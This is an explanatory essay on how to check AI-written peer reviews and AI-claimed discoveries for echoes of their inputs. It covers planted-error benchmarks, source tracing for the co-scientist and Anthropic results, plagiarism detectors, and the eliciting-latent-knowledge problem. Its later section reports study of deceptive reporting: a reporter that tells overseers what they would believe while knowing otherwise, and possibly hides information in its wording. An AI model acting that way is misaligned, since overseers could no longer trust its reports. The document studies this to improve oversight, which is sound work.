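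*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang et al., 2024) made this comparison for 500 papers that stated their limitations. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, both wrote the AI reviews and compared the texts. It reduced each text to a list of criticisms, paired similar ones and rated each pair from 5 to 10. A pair counted as a match if it scored at least 7, which means the two points largely agree but may differ in detail. Consistency is the number of matches divided by the number of points in one of the two lists.

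By this measure, AI reviews were 4.5 times as consistent with the stated limitations as human reviews. One paper, on a method that adds noise during training, listed four limitations: the evaluation relied mainly on one benchmark, the largest models weren't tested, the settings were fixed, and the reason the method worked was unknown. GPT-4o's review listed the same four points as weaknesses. Reviews by three open-weight models also followed the stated limitations more closely than human reviews did.

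We can't tell from the ratio how much of a typical AI review was repetition. Depending on which list is used as the total, a reviewer can also score higher just by listing more criticisms. Some of the gap may come from human reviewers who noticed a weakness but left it out because the authors had already admitted it.

Ye and colleagues worry that authors could exploit AI reviewers' habit of repeating the weaknesses a paper discloses. An author could disclose a minor weakness, such as a missing experiment, and run the experiment while waiting for the reviews. When the AI reviewer raises that weakness, the author can respond with the results.

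A reviewer can also have good reason to raise a limitation that the paper already admits. Suppose a paper's title implies a result about all models, but one sentence in the text discloses that the experiments covered only small ones. A reviewer who objects that this undermines the main claim tells the editor how much the limitation matters, but the comparison with the paper's text would probably count the objection as a match. To check for copying, the editor can delete that sentence from the paper and rerun the review a few times.

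### What newer reviewers criticise

The figure of 4.5 describes models from 2024. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) deleted the limitations from 21 papers to test whether the scores from three much newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, would change. For comparison, Guo deleted background text of the same length from each paper. Removing the limitations lowered the papers' estimated percentile rank by only 1.1 points with the GPT models and 1.4 with Opus 5.5, and both changes could be due to chance. Authors therefore seem to lose little by disclosing limitations, but the models' written criticisms could still repeat those disclosures.

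Newer Claude models also use the limitations section as a reason to praise the paper. Models from Opus 5 onward listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50% to 67% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6.

Guo also had GPT-6.1 Sol check the weaknesses raised by two Claude models against the text of 30 papers. The text supported 87% of those from Opus 4.6 and 83% of those from Opus 5.5. But a weakness copied from a paper's limitations section would also count as supported.

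In August 2026, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez looked for weaknesses that reviewers raise repeatedly in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* They collected human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review the same papers, and sorted the weaknesses into 14 themes. The AI reviewers complained more often about missing baselines (comparisons with rival methods), while the human reviewers complained more often about computing costs.

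They didn't compare the criticisms with the authors' stated limitations, so their results can't update the earlier figure. The results are weak evidence of generic criticism, like that in the GPT-4 review described earlier, because a request for more baselines would suit most machine-learning papers. But the same theme would include a reviewer who named the one rival method that matters, so counting themes can't distinguish generic requests from specific ones.

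According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), the latest models take most of their criticism from a paper's appendix, which earlier models did not do. Such criticism would often tell an editor who has read only the main text something new, though it may not affect the main claim. Some authors put their limitations in the appendix, so a few of these criticisms may also repeat what the paper already says.

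An AI reviewer could help by marking where each point came from. The system in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) labels every limitation it lists as stated by the authors, inferred, derived from peer review or drawn from cited work. If the labels are right, the editor can skip the limitations the authors stated themselves.

### Damaging the argument

The editor can change the paper and see whether the review changes, instead of asking where a criticism came from. Ye and colleagues did this crudely by deleting everything after the introduction. One reviewing system's average rating fell only from 5.34 to 5.11 out of 10, and another's from 5.82 to 5.76. The first system praised the "novel methodology" even when given a file with no paper in it.

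Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made much smaller changes. They treat a paper's argument as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions and the conclusions support the main findings. A language model then rewrote a few passages to break one of the links, in one of three ways:

- It overstated a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or removing a condition.
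- It added an unsupported result to a conclusion. A paper that had measured a 5% gain in accuracy now also reported "an even greater improvement of 7%", which no experiment showed.
- It weakened a result but left the conclusion alone. In one table, a score of 0.907 became 0.807.

Any change to a paper can alter an AI review, so the researchers also made harmless edits. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language errors or moved the tables. A reviewer that follows the argument should react more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones. In total, the researchers produced 931 altered versions of 133 papers.

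For each version, the researchers measured how much the review differed from the review of the original paper in its number of comments about soundness, its share of positive remarks and its overall score. None of the AI reviewers tested, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reacted significantly more to the damaging edits on any of the three measures.

To check that the test could detect a good reviewer, the researchers built an artificial one that paraphrased the original review, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. Its reviews differed significantly between damaging and harmless edits on all three measures. Averaged over the measures, this difference was 1.70 times the normal variation after harmless edits, compared with at most 0.13 times for the real systems.

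The harmless edits changed the reviews a great deal. Of all the points made in either a review of the original or a review of a harmlessly edited version, only 27% to 57% appeared in both, depending on the system. An editor who changed one number and got a different review could easily conclude that the reviewer had noticed the change, even though changing the spelling would have had the same effect.

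Some of the edits meant to damage the papers may have done little harm. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits made the paper unsound, but they often disagreed about individual cases, such as whether inserting "significant" was an error. The averages could also hide a reviewer that occasionally catches a flaw.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, reused 115 of the damaged papers, each with one flaw, and counted how often a review listed that flaw among the weaknesses. Their own system, ProReviewer, found 27% of the flaws. The best of the six other systems found 21%, although it ran on a model about fifty times larger. The gap is about seven papers, so it could be due to chance.

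ProReviewer keeps a log of the paper's claims, its own open questions and its findings, and uses the log to decide which section to read next. Every strength or weakness in its review must cite a log entry. In some failures, ProReviewer had recorded the flaw in its log but left it out of the review. An editor who saw only the review would wrongly conclude the system had missed the flaw.

### Counting planted errors

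A planted error is a known mistake that a tester puts in a document to see whether a reviewer finds it without being told. For a November 2026 benchmark reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors ranged from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims. An AI judge decided whether any of a reviewer's comments matched each error.

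The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, all the systems found 93, because they missed partly different errors. (A later section examines how strongly models' errors are correlated.)

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant, along with the details of their preregistration, a plan that researchers file before collecting data. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. An omission doesn't contradict anything else in the paper, as an altered number might, so the reviewer has to know what a paper of this kind should contain.

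A reviewer could also find such an omission without reading the paper by ending every review with a request to disclose all measures. To rule this out, the tester can run the reviewer on the original paper too and give no credit for a comment that appears in both reviews.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in finding its 71 errors, so more than 400 were about something else. Some of these may have been right, because the original papers had their own flaws, but nobody checked. The eleven systems in the results table made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper. An editor who pooled them to find the 93 errors would have to read them all.

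Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did measure false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and had each system review clean copies as well. The errors were of four types (mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems) and ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle citation error might slightly misquote a value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

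The choice of model mattered most. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check, they found 61.3%, 53.3% and 37.3%. The instructions helped all three models more on the machine-learning papers, where GPT-5.5 reached 81.1%, the highest rate in the study.

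Instructions also affected whether a system used its tools. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Opus 4.7, could run programs and download papers. When asked only for a referee report, it read the paper and replied without using these tools, and it found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With the long instructions, it wrote programs to check the calculations and found 61.0%, but it still never downloaded a cited paper. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, must retrieve the cited papers it checks. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%.

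On the clean copies, AI judges rated fewer than 10% of most systems' objections as clearly false. Among the stronger systems, the figure was 3% for general objections, but 30% for mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% for those in machine learning. An editor should therefore check a claimed mistake in a proof before acting on it. The judges could also be wrong. The researchers compared them with a human on only one paper, and only on whether reviewers had found the planted errors.

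### Planted errors and real ones

A planted error may be easier to find than a natural one. A benchmark in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) allows a rough comparison. Teo, Yamada and colleagues had a language model map the claims and evidence in 257 conference papers and count the links between each statement and a main claim. They then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claims, each in its own copy of a paper.

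Their own system, which reads the main text three times before it writes a review, caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim. The next best existing system caught about a quarter as many. A contradiction counted as caught if any of four reviews identified it. Detection rates were generally lower for contradictions further from the main claims.

Teo and colleagues also tested the systems on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake. Teo and colleagues' own system identified the mistake in 16% of cases, or 26% if similar criticisms also counted. The other systems identified it in 2% to 9% of cases by the stricter standard.

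Some of this drop may occur because planted text reads oddly. Human raters looked at 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% didn't fit well with the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. The withdrawn papers were also a harder test. Most were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewing systems were designed for machine learning. Some withdrawal notices were so vague that a judge couldn't tell whether a review had found the same problem. The authors had missed these mistakes before posting the papers, so they had probably already fixed the ones that were easiest to find.

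The difference matters most when a reviewer finds nothing. Suppose the editor thinks there is a 50% chance that a paper contains a serious error, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer catches 70% of serious errors and reports none, the probability of an error falls to about 23%. If the reviewer catches only 26%, it falls only to about 43%. An editor who relied on the detection rate for planted errors would therefore be much too confident that the paper is sound.

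### Why the detection rates differ

| Study | What the reviewer had to notice | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dycke and Gurevych | A broken link in the argument | A larger average change than after harmless edits | No significant effect |
| Fang and colleagues | The same kind of flaw | The flaw appears among the weaknesses | 27% |
| Litvak | Altered or deleted text in psychology papers | A comment matches the error | 71% |
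| Zubeldia and colleagues | Errors in mathematics, numbers, citations and general content | The review identifies the error | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |
| Teo and colleagues, planted | A contradiction in a main claim | Any of four reviews identifies it | Over 70% |
| Teo and colleagues, real | The mistake that led to a withdrawal | The review identifies it | 16% to 26% |

The first two rows use the same collection of flaws but measure different things. If a reviewer mentions one flaw in five and otherwise writes much the same review, its average score hardly moves, but the direct count is 20%. The reviewers also differed, so the counting method may not explain the whole change.

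The systems in the first two rows were mostly older or smaller than those that found 70% or more. Many also received only a general request for a review. Dycke and Gurevych point out that a review can't mention every concern, so a reviewer might omit a flaw in the argument because it rates the paper's lack of novelty as more important. Systems with detailed instructions to check calculations and citations have less reason to omit an error.

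The errors also differ in how they can be found. A reviewer can recognise a wrong version of a standard formula from memory, but has to compare distant parts of the paper to notice that a claim goes beyond the experiments. The tester has a lot of control over how hard the errors are to find. Litvak's first set was so basic that it couldn't separate the systems, and the benchmark became harder only after several revisions. A detection rate therefore has little meaning without examples of the errors.

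### What a caught error shows

When a reviewer finds a planted error, the tester learns that the reviewer read that passage closely enough to notice a problem of that kind. She learns nothing new about the paper, because she already knew about the error. The find is useful evidence against the worst kind of echo, a review written without reading the paper, but it doesn't show that the reviewer's other remarks tell her anything new. A review could correctly report an altered number in a table, then repeat the limitations the author already listed and ask for more baselines.

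The editor has to judge those remarks separately. She can set aside any that match the limitations section or that the same system makes about unrelated papers, then check a sample of the rest for accuracy. The engineer should be just as careful, because her AI reviewer might find a fault she planted in the payment code but still copy its diagnosis of the cache from her request.

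## Tracing whether a research result was already in the inputs

An editor can check a review for points copied from a paper's limitations section because she knows which text to compare it with. A discovery reported by an AI system is harder to check because the answer could have come from a paper someone gave it, a web page it opened, its training data or a remark by the scientist running it. The discovery is an echo if the scientist supplied the answer herself. If it came from a paper she has never read, she has learned something, but she would be wrong to announce it as new.

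### How to run a source check

The overseer first lists everything that could have reached the system: the prompt, the papers and files she supplied, its searches and the pages it opened, its training data, and any human guidance. Guidance is the easiest to overlook, and includes rejecting the first ten answers or choosing one of twenty reports to follow up. If the overseer already favoured an answer, she can also rerun the system with the opposite hypothesis, as in the earlier tests of sycophancy.

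If someone kept logs, they should cover most of this list. They don't cover training data, which developers rarely let outsiders search. She can at least ask the model the same question without the supplied material to see what it can answer from training alone.

She then breaks the result into claims, finds the earliest source of each, and checks whether the system had access to that source. Suppose the engineer's reviewer reports that customers see outdated prices only after the service switches to its backup database. The backup runs a few minutes behind, and the cache then keeps the old price for 24 hours. The 24-hour setting is in the configuration file she supplied, and the delay is in the database's public manual. But neither document connects the two, and her request didn't mention the backup. That leaves the connection and the prediction that the fault follows each switch, which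 she can check against her records.

Finding a claim in the inputs shows only that the system could have taken it from there. The overseer can learn more by removing that source and running the system again.

### Time-split tests

A time-split test checks whether a system can make a discovery using only material from before people made it. The tester picks a discovery with a known date and a model whose training data ends before that date. She blocks later documents from the model's searches, then asks the question that the discovery answered. If no later material gets through, the model can't have copied a correct answer from the published discovery, although older papers may contain all the parts of that answer.

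Such tests are easiest with small models, because researchers can train a new one for each date. *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) trained models of word use on abstracts from before a series of cut-off years. It then ranked materials by how closely their names were associated with the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. The 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied for this purpose were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in such studies within five years. This doesn't show that the materials worked well, because the models may have predicted only what researchers would try next.

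Training a large language model for each date would be far too expensive, so testers usually rely on the developer's stated cut-off. The result may still be in the model's inputs. Developers may continue training a model on newer material after the cut-off. The discovery may also have circulated in talks, theses and preprints (papers posted before peer review) well before official publication. A search tool can also return an old page that someone has since updated.

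A tester who knows the answer may also give it away without noticing, by wording the question in a way that points to it or by supplying only the papers that turned out to matter. She may also mark the answers too generously. If a system lists five hypotheses and each independently has a 10% chance of resembling the right one by luck, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. It helps to have someone who doesn't know the answer write the question, and to decide in advance how many guesses count.

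### The co-scientist and the bacterial tails

A tester can avoid some of these problems by using an unpublished discovery. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London tested Google's AI co-scientist this way. The co-scientist is a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

The team studies cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Because a given tail fits only certain bacteria, the team wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached several species. After years of experiments, they found that a cf-PICI builds its own head and joins it to tails from different phages, which lets it enter different bacteria.

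Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues (2025) put their research question to the co-scientist before publishing their finding. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution*, they report that its top-ranked hypothesis, which took two days to produce, matched the finding. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that Google said it didn't.

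The system's inputs did contain much of the answer, however. The team had supplied a page of background and two papers. One was their own 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. A source check might look like this:

| Part of the hypothesis | Source | Available to the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The same cf-PICIs occur in different species | The team's question | Yes |
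| cf-PICIs build heads but take their tails from phages | The 2023 paper | Yes |
| A phage's tail helps determine which bacteria it can enter | Textbook biology | Almost certainly, through training |
| Tails from different phages let cf-PICIs enter different species | The team's unpublished experiments | Apparently not |

Only the last row remains, and Michael Le Page's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists "superpowers"?* (New Scientist, 2025) gives its background. When the team wrote the 2023 paper, they thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the heads can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Le Page suggests that the co-scientist may have found the answer because it missed the apparent restriction that had held the researchers back. Penadés told him that everything had already been published, but in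 separate pieces, and the system had put them together.

Some human discoveries also fit that description. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil can improve blood flow, while another described poor circulation in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that makes fingers cold and numb. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. A reader who knew only one group of papers could not have found the proposal there.

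The case for counting the co-scientist's answer as new is similar. None of the supplied papers took the final step, and the researchers who wrote the 2023 paper, who knew it best, had not taken that step at the time. Even if the answer could be derived from the papers, it could be useful to a reader who would not have derived it.

However, the final inference was small for a reader who had just learned that cf-PICIs take phage tails and was then asked how they reach so many species. The team also knew the answer when they wrote the question and chose the papers, although the 2023 paper was an obvious one to include.

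A shortcut baseline could measure the size of the step. The tester would give the same page and papers to phage biologists who don't know the answer and to an ordinary language model, then count how many of them suggest tails from different phages.

Penadés's team learned little about cf-PICIs from the top hypothesis, because they had already done the experiments. They may have learned more from the other four. Penadés told the BBC that all four made sense, and that the team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it.

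### Anthropic's CRISPR-like system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a result that is harder to trace. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude discovered the system in phages and credits Anthropic's scientists with only high-level direction. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing method, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

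According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked 3,500 candidate systems from these and wrote reports on 20. One system, named ART by Anthropic, combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. In laboratory tests, infected bacteria copied the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA, but nobody knows what the system does.

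Parts of this result were already in the literature. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase itself. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, also notes that such enzymes in bacteria and similar organisms often work with a partner protein and RNA from neighbouring DNA. The claim of novelty therefore rests on the row of repeats and this particular partner, which Anthropic says Claude appears to have been the first to notice.

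Mario Rodríguez Mestre says that his unpublished research describes the same patterns, and he told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". He used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, and kept analyses of these systems and drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, also reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

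Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. According to Recul, he thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. That fits Mestre's view but is weak evidence for it, since the project also needed biologists for the laboratory work.

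Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, The New York Times reported in September. If so, Claude didn't get the finding from training on Mestre's conversations, and the biologists didn't read them. The reply leaves open how much the biologists guided the search and whether they had heard of the pattern some other way.

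The strongest evidence for Anthropic's account is in the agents' session transcripts. According to Yoon and colleagues, these show that Claude examined the DNA sequences directly and recognised the unusual repeats. They attribute the recognition to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that Claude found the repeats in the data. It is weaker evidence of why the agents were looking there, and the earlier experiments with hints showed that models often leave out what influenced them.

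An independent biologist could settle more of the dispute by comparing dated copies of Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's paper, claim by claim. That would show who had the finding first, but not whether either text drew on the other. An auditor with access to the training data could also search it for distinctive phrases from the drafts.

Anthropic could also ask the same model about the enzyme without giving it any DNA data. If the model describes the repeats in detail, it probably learned about them in training. Another test is to remove the repeats from the data and run the agent again. If the agent relied on the data, it should stop reporting them.

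To show how much people contributed, Anthropic could publish every prompt, including those from abandoned runs, and explain how it chose ART from the 20 reports. Outside biologists could then repeat the search with their own prompt. If their agents also picked out ART, Anthropic's guidance probably mattered little.

Even if Mestre made the finding first, Anthropic's biologists may have learned of the repeats from Claude. The finding would then have been new to them, and their mistake would have been to say that no one had made it before.

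### A result that others could reproduce

The origin of a result matters less when the overseer can check the result directly, as in Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects digital communications, depend on numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied these seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

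People trying to trace the seeds had followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. An internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour that an ordinary random number generator, initialized from the clock, had produced them.

The model's answer contradicted what the searchers believed, so it didn't echo that belief. A wrong answer could also contradict it, but anyone can check this one by running the proposed generator and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation would have almost no chance of producing an exact match. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he reproduced the result.

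Most research proposals offer no such test. Their readers often have to judge novelty from the text alone.

### When experts look for copying

In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents might be plagiarised and to search for the sources.

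Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were published showcase examples, four from Si and colleagues and ten papers from a system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers.

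The researchers then asked each suspected source's authors whether they agreed. Counting only the cases these authors confirmed, 14% of the documents scored 5 and 10% scored 4, for a total of 24%. Including cases in which the source's authors could not be reached, the total was 36%. The confirmed cases included two of Si and colleagues' four examples and three of the ten papers from The AI Scientist.

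One of Si and colleagues' examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", shows why the first group of experts could have missed the copying. It proposed a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is, and each step corresponded to one in a 2023 paper. But the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph" in the proposal, so a reader who didn't know the paper could easily think the idea was new.

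The instruction to look for plagiarism may have made the experts too ready to find it. In four cases, the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study also included no human-written proposals, so it can't show whether people borrow less. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. They also considered only papers from before April 2024, when Claude's training data ends. The system that wrote the new proposals could search for papers online, so it may have borrowed from later ones.

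*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, by Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), suggests that more elaborate systems can avoid the problem. Six experts rated the novelty of proposals from five kinds of system. Two, one modelled on Google's co-scientist and one using Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 4.17 out of 5, compared with 2.17 for a system that only criticised and revised its own drafts. But the researchers did not check for plagiarism, and novelty ratings failed to catch the copied example, so these scores show only how new the proposals seemed to the experts.

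### Automated searches for the source

The system that wrote the 36 new proposals already had a plagiarism filter, which searched an academic database for similar papers and then had a language model compare the closest ones with the proposal. The filter removed only about 1% of proposals, and the documents the experts scored 5 had passed this kind of check.

To find out why such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. They then tested several detectors.

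| Detector | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching a database | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, searching a database | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0 of 36 |

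The models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. But every proposal in this test was a copy, so a detector that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%. The figures don't show how often these detectors would wrongly flag an original proposal.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested the search for sources separately. Language models wrote 200 papers, each by merging two, three or four real ones, and the entrants had to find those sources among 100,000 scientific articles. The winning system placed 85% of the sources among its top ten suggestions for each paper and 96% among its top hundred. A standard keyword search placed 58% in the top ten, and only four of the six teams beat it overall.

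The winning system searched for each sentence separately, using both its exact words and its meaning, and combined the results. Short searches probably work better because a sentence usually comes from one source, while a whole paper mixes several. Keyword search did fairly well because the rewriting often left specialised terms unchanged.

These figures are much better than the 2025 figures, but the tasks were very different. Every source was in the collection, and the contest contained no original papers. AI judges had also selected the 200 test papers partly because they still contained recognisable traces of their sources.

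Greiner-Petter and colleagues made a second set of 543 papers without that selection. The best system tested on it placed 80% of sources in its top ten, although the overall winner was not tested on this set. The researchers warn that some of these papers may no longer contain enough source material to count as plagiarism. Even in the selected set, one paper on digital health had no obvious connection to its supposed sources, which were about video production and image recognition, so a paper in a system's inputs may have contributed nothing to its output.

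The models wrote the selected papers in stages, by merging two sources and then adding others one at a time. Most teams' systems often found the last source but missed the first two. A research agent that redrafts an idea many times may therefore leave few traces of the idea's original sources. Searching for sources this way is most useful to an overseer for getting a short list of papers to read.

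### Where source checks break

A search can't find a source that nobody has published, such as Mestre's drafts. As with planted errors, how reassuring it is to find nothing depends on the detection rate, which here depends on what the collection contains. Suppose an overseer thinks it 50% likely that a result is borrowed, and her search finds 85% of the sources in its collection. If she finds nothing, that probability falls to about 13% when the collection holds every possible source, but only to about 37% when the collection holds half of them.

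A match between the system's result and earlier work doesn't prove copying, because two groups working with the same data can find the same thing independently. Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than a shared main idea. If both use the same odd cut-off value or contain the same mistake, copying becomes much more likely. The overseer also needs to show that the system could have had access to the earlier work.

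Whether a new combination of old parts counts as a new result is a matter of judgement. If an overseer splits a result into small enough pieces, she can find an earlier source for nearly every one, even in a brilliant proof. Gupta and Pruthi counted a proposal as plagiarised if it took a large part of its method from two or three papers without crediting them. By that standard, a critic might object to the co-scientist's hypothesis, which Penadés described as a combination of published pieces. It helps to treat the combination as a separate claim and look for an earlier source that contains it. The 2023 paper on stolen tails did not explain how cf-PICIs cross between species, whereas the paper behind "Semantic Resonance" already contained the whole method.

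A source check can't identify an echo by itself, because a copied result can still inform an overseer who has never read the source, such as the forum post in the earlier plagiarism example. An echo can also have no published source. A search of the published literature would have found no earlier source for the co-scientist's main hypothesis, but Penadés's team already had the answer in their own laboratory.

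## Repeating earlier judgements: trained imitation and shared errors

Suppose the engineer's company trains its AI reviewer on her diagnoses from the past five years. The reviewer could learn to find faults in code or to predict what she would conclude. If it learns to predict her, it may blame the cache because she usually does. Leaving her suspicion of the cache out of the request wouldn't prevent this echo, because the reviewer learned it from her past diagnoses.

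### What the model knows and what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a picture of the diamond. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The aim is therefore to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

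People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, and two very different reporters would match those answers. A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe and gives that as its answer.

Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get them all right. Both reporters match every label, so the honest one scores no higher than the other. If people get 20 cases wrong, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels because it reproduces their mistakes, while the direct translator matches only 980. The two reporters differ only where a person would be fooled, which is where the overseer most needs help. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar failure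 as its example of misalignment, in which a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong.

Christiano and colleagues look for a remedy by proposing training methods and trying to describe a possible situation in which each one fails. They first consider improving the training data by having someone tamper with the camera and label the cases, since she would know about tampering that an observer might miss. But a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough observer would also match her labels, and it would still miss tricks that no person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but the predictor might still learn faster than people could. People could also adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

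They then consider penalties based on how the reporter works.

| Penalise the reporter for | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs to locate a few concepts, not model all of human reasoning | In a very large predictor, locating the concepts could be more complex than modelling a person |
| Computation | It can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating human reasoning could be cheap on the training cases |
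| Relying on late steps in the predictor's calculation | It can answer before the predictor has worked out the whole video | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
| Working with many different predictors | It depends on the details of one predictor | A human simulator could check for that predictor and answer nonsensically with any other |
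| Inconsistent answers across cases | True answers fit together | A human simulator could keep its false answers consistent |

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI system with another task, because true information should be useful. But a reporter could pass information to the second system through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't check.

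These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often real training produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say their objection to consistency checks is far from conclusive. Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### Do strong models copy a weak supervisor?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested for imitation at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

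PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

A perfect copy of the supervisor scores 0, and a student that performs as well as one trained on correct labels scores 1.

To measure copying directly, Burns and colleagues counted how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer, separately for questions the supervisor got right and wrong. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and its student agrees with it on 65 of those 70 and on 18 of the 30 errors. The student is right on 65 + 12 = 77 questions, and if the ceiling is 90, PGR is 7/20, or 35%. If the student repeated only 8 of the errors, it would be right on 87 questions and PGR would be 85%.

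Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, so they weren't simply copying. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, a task that developers use in training real assistants.

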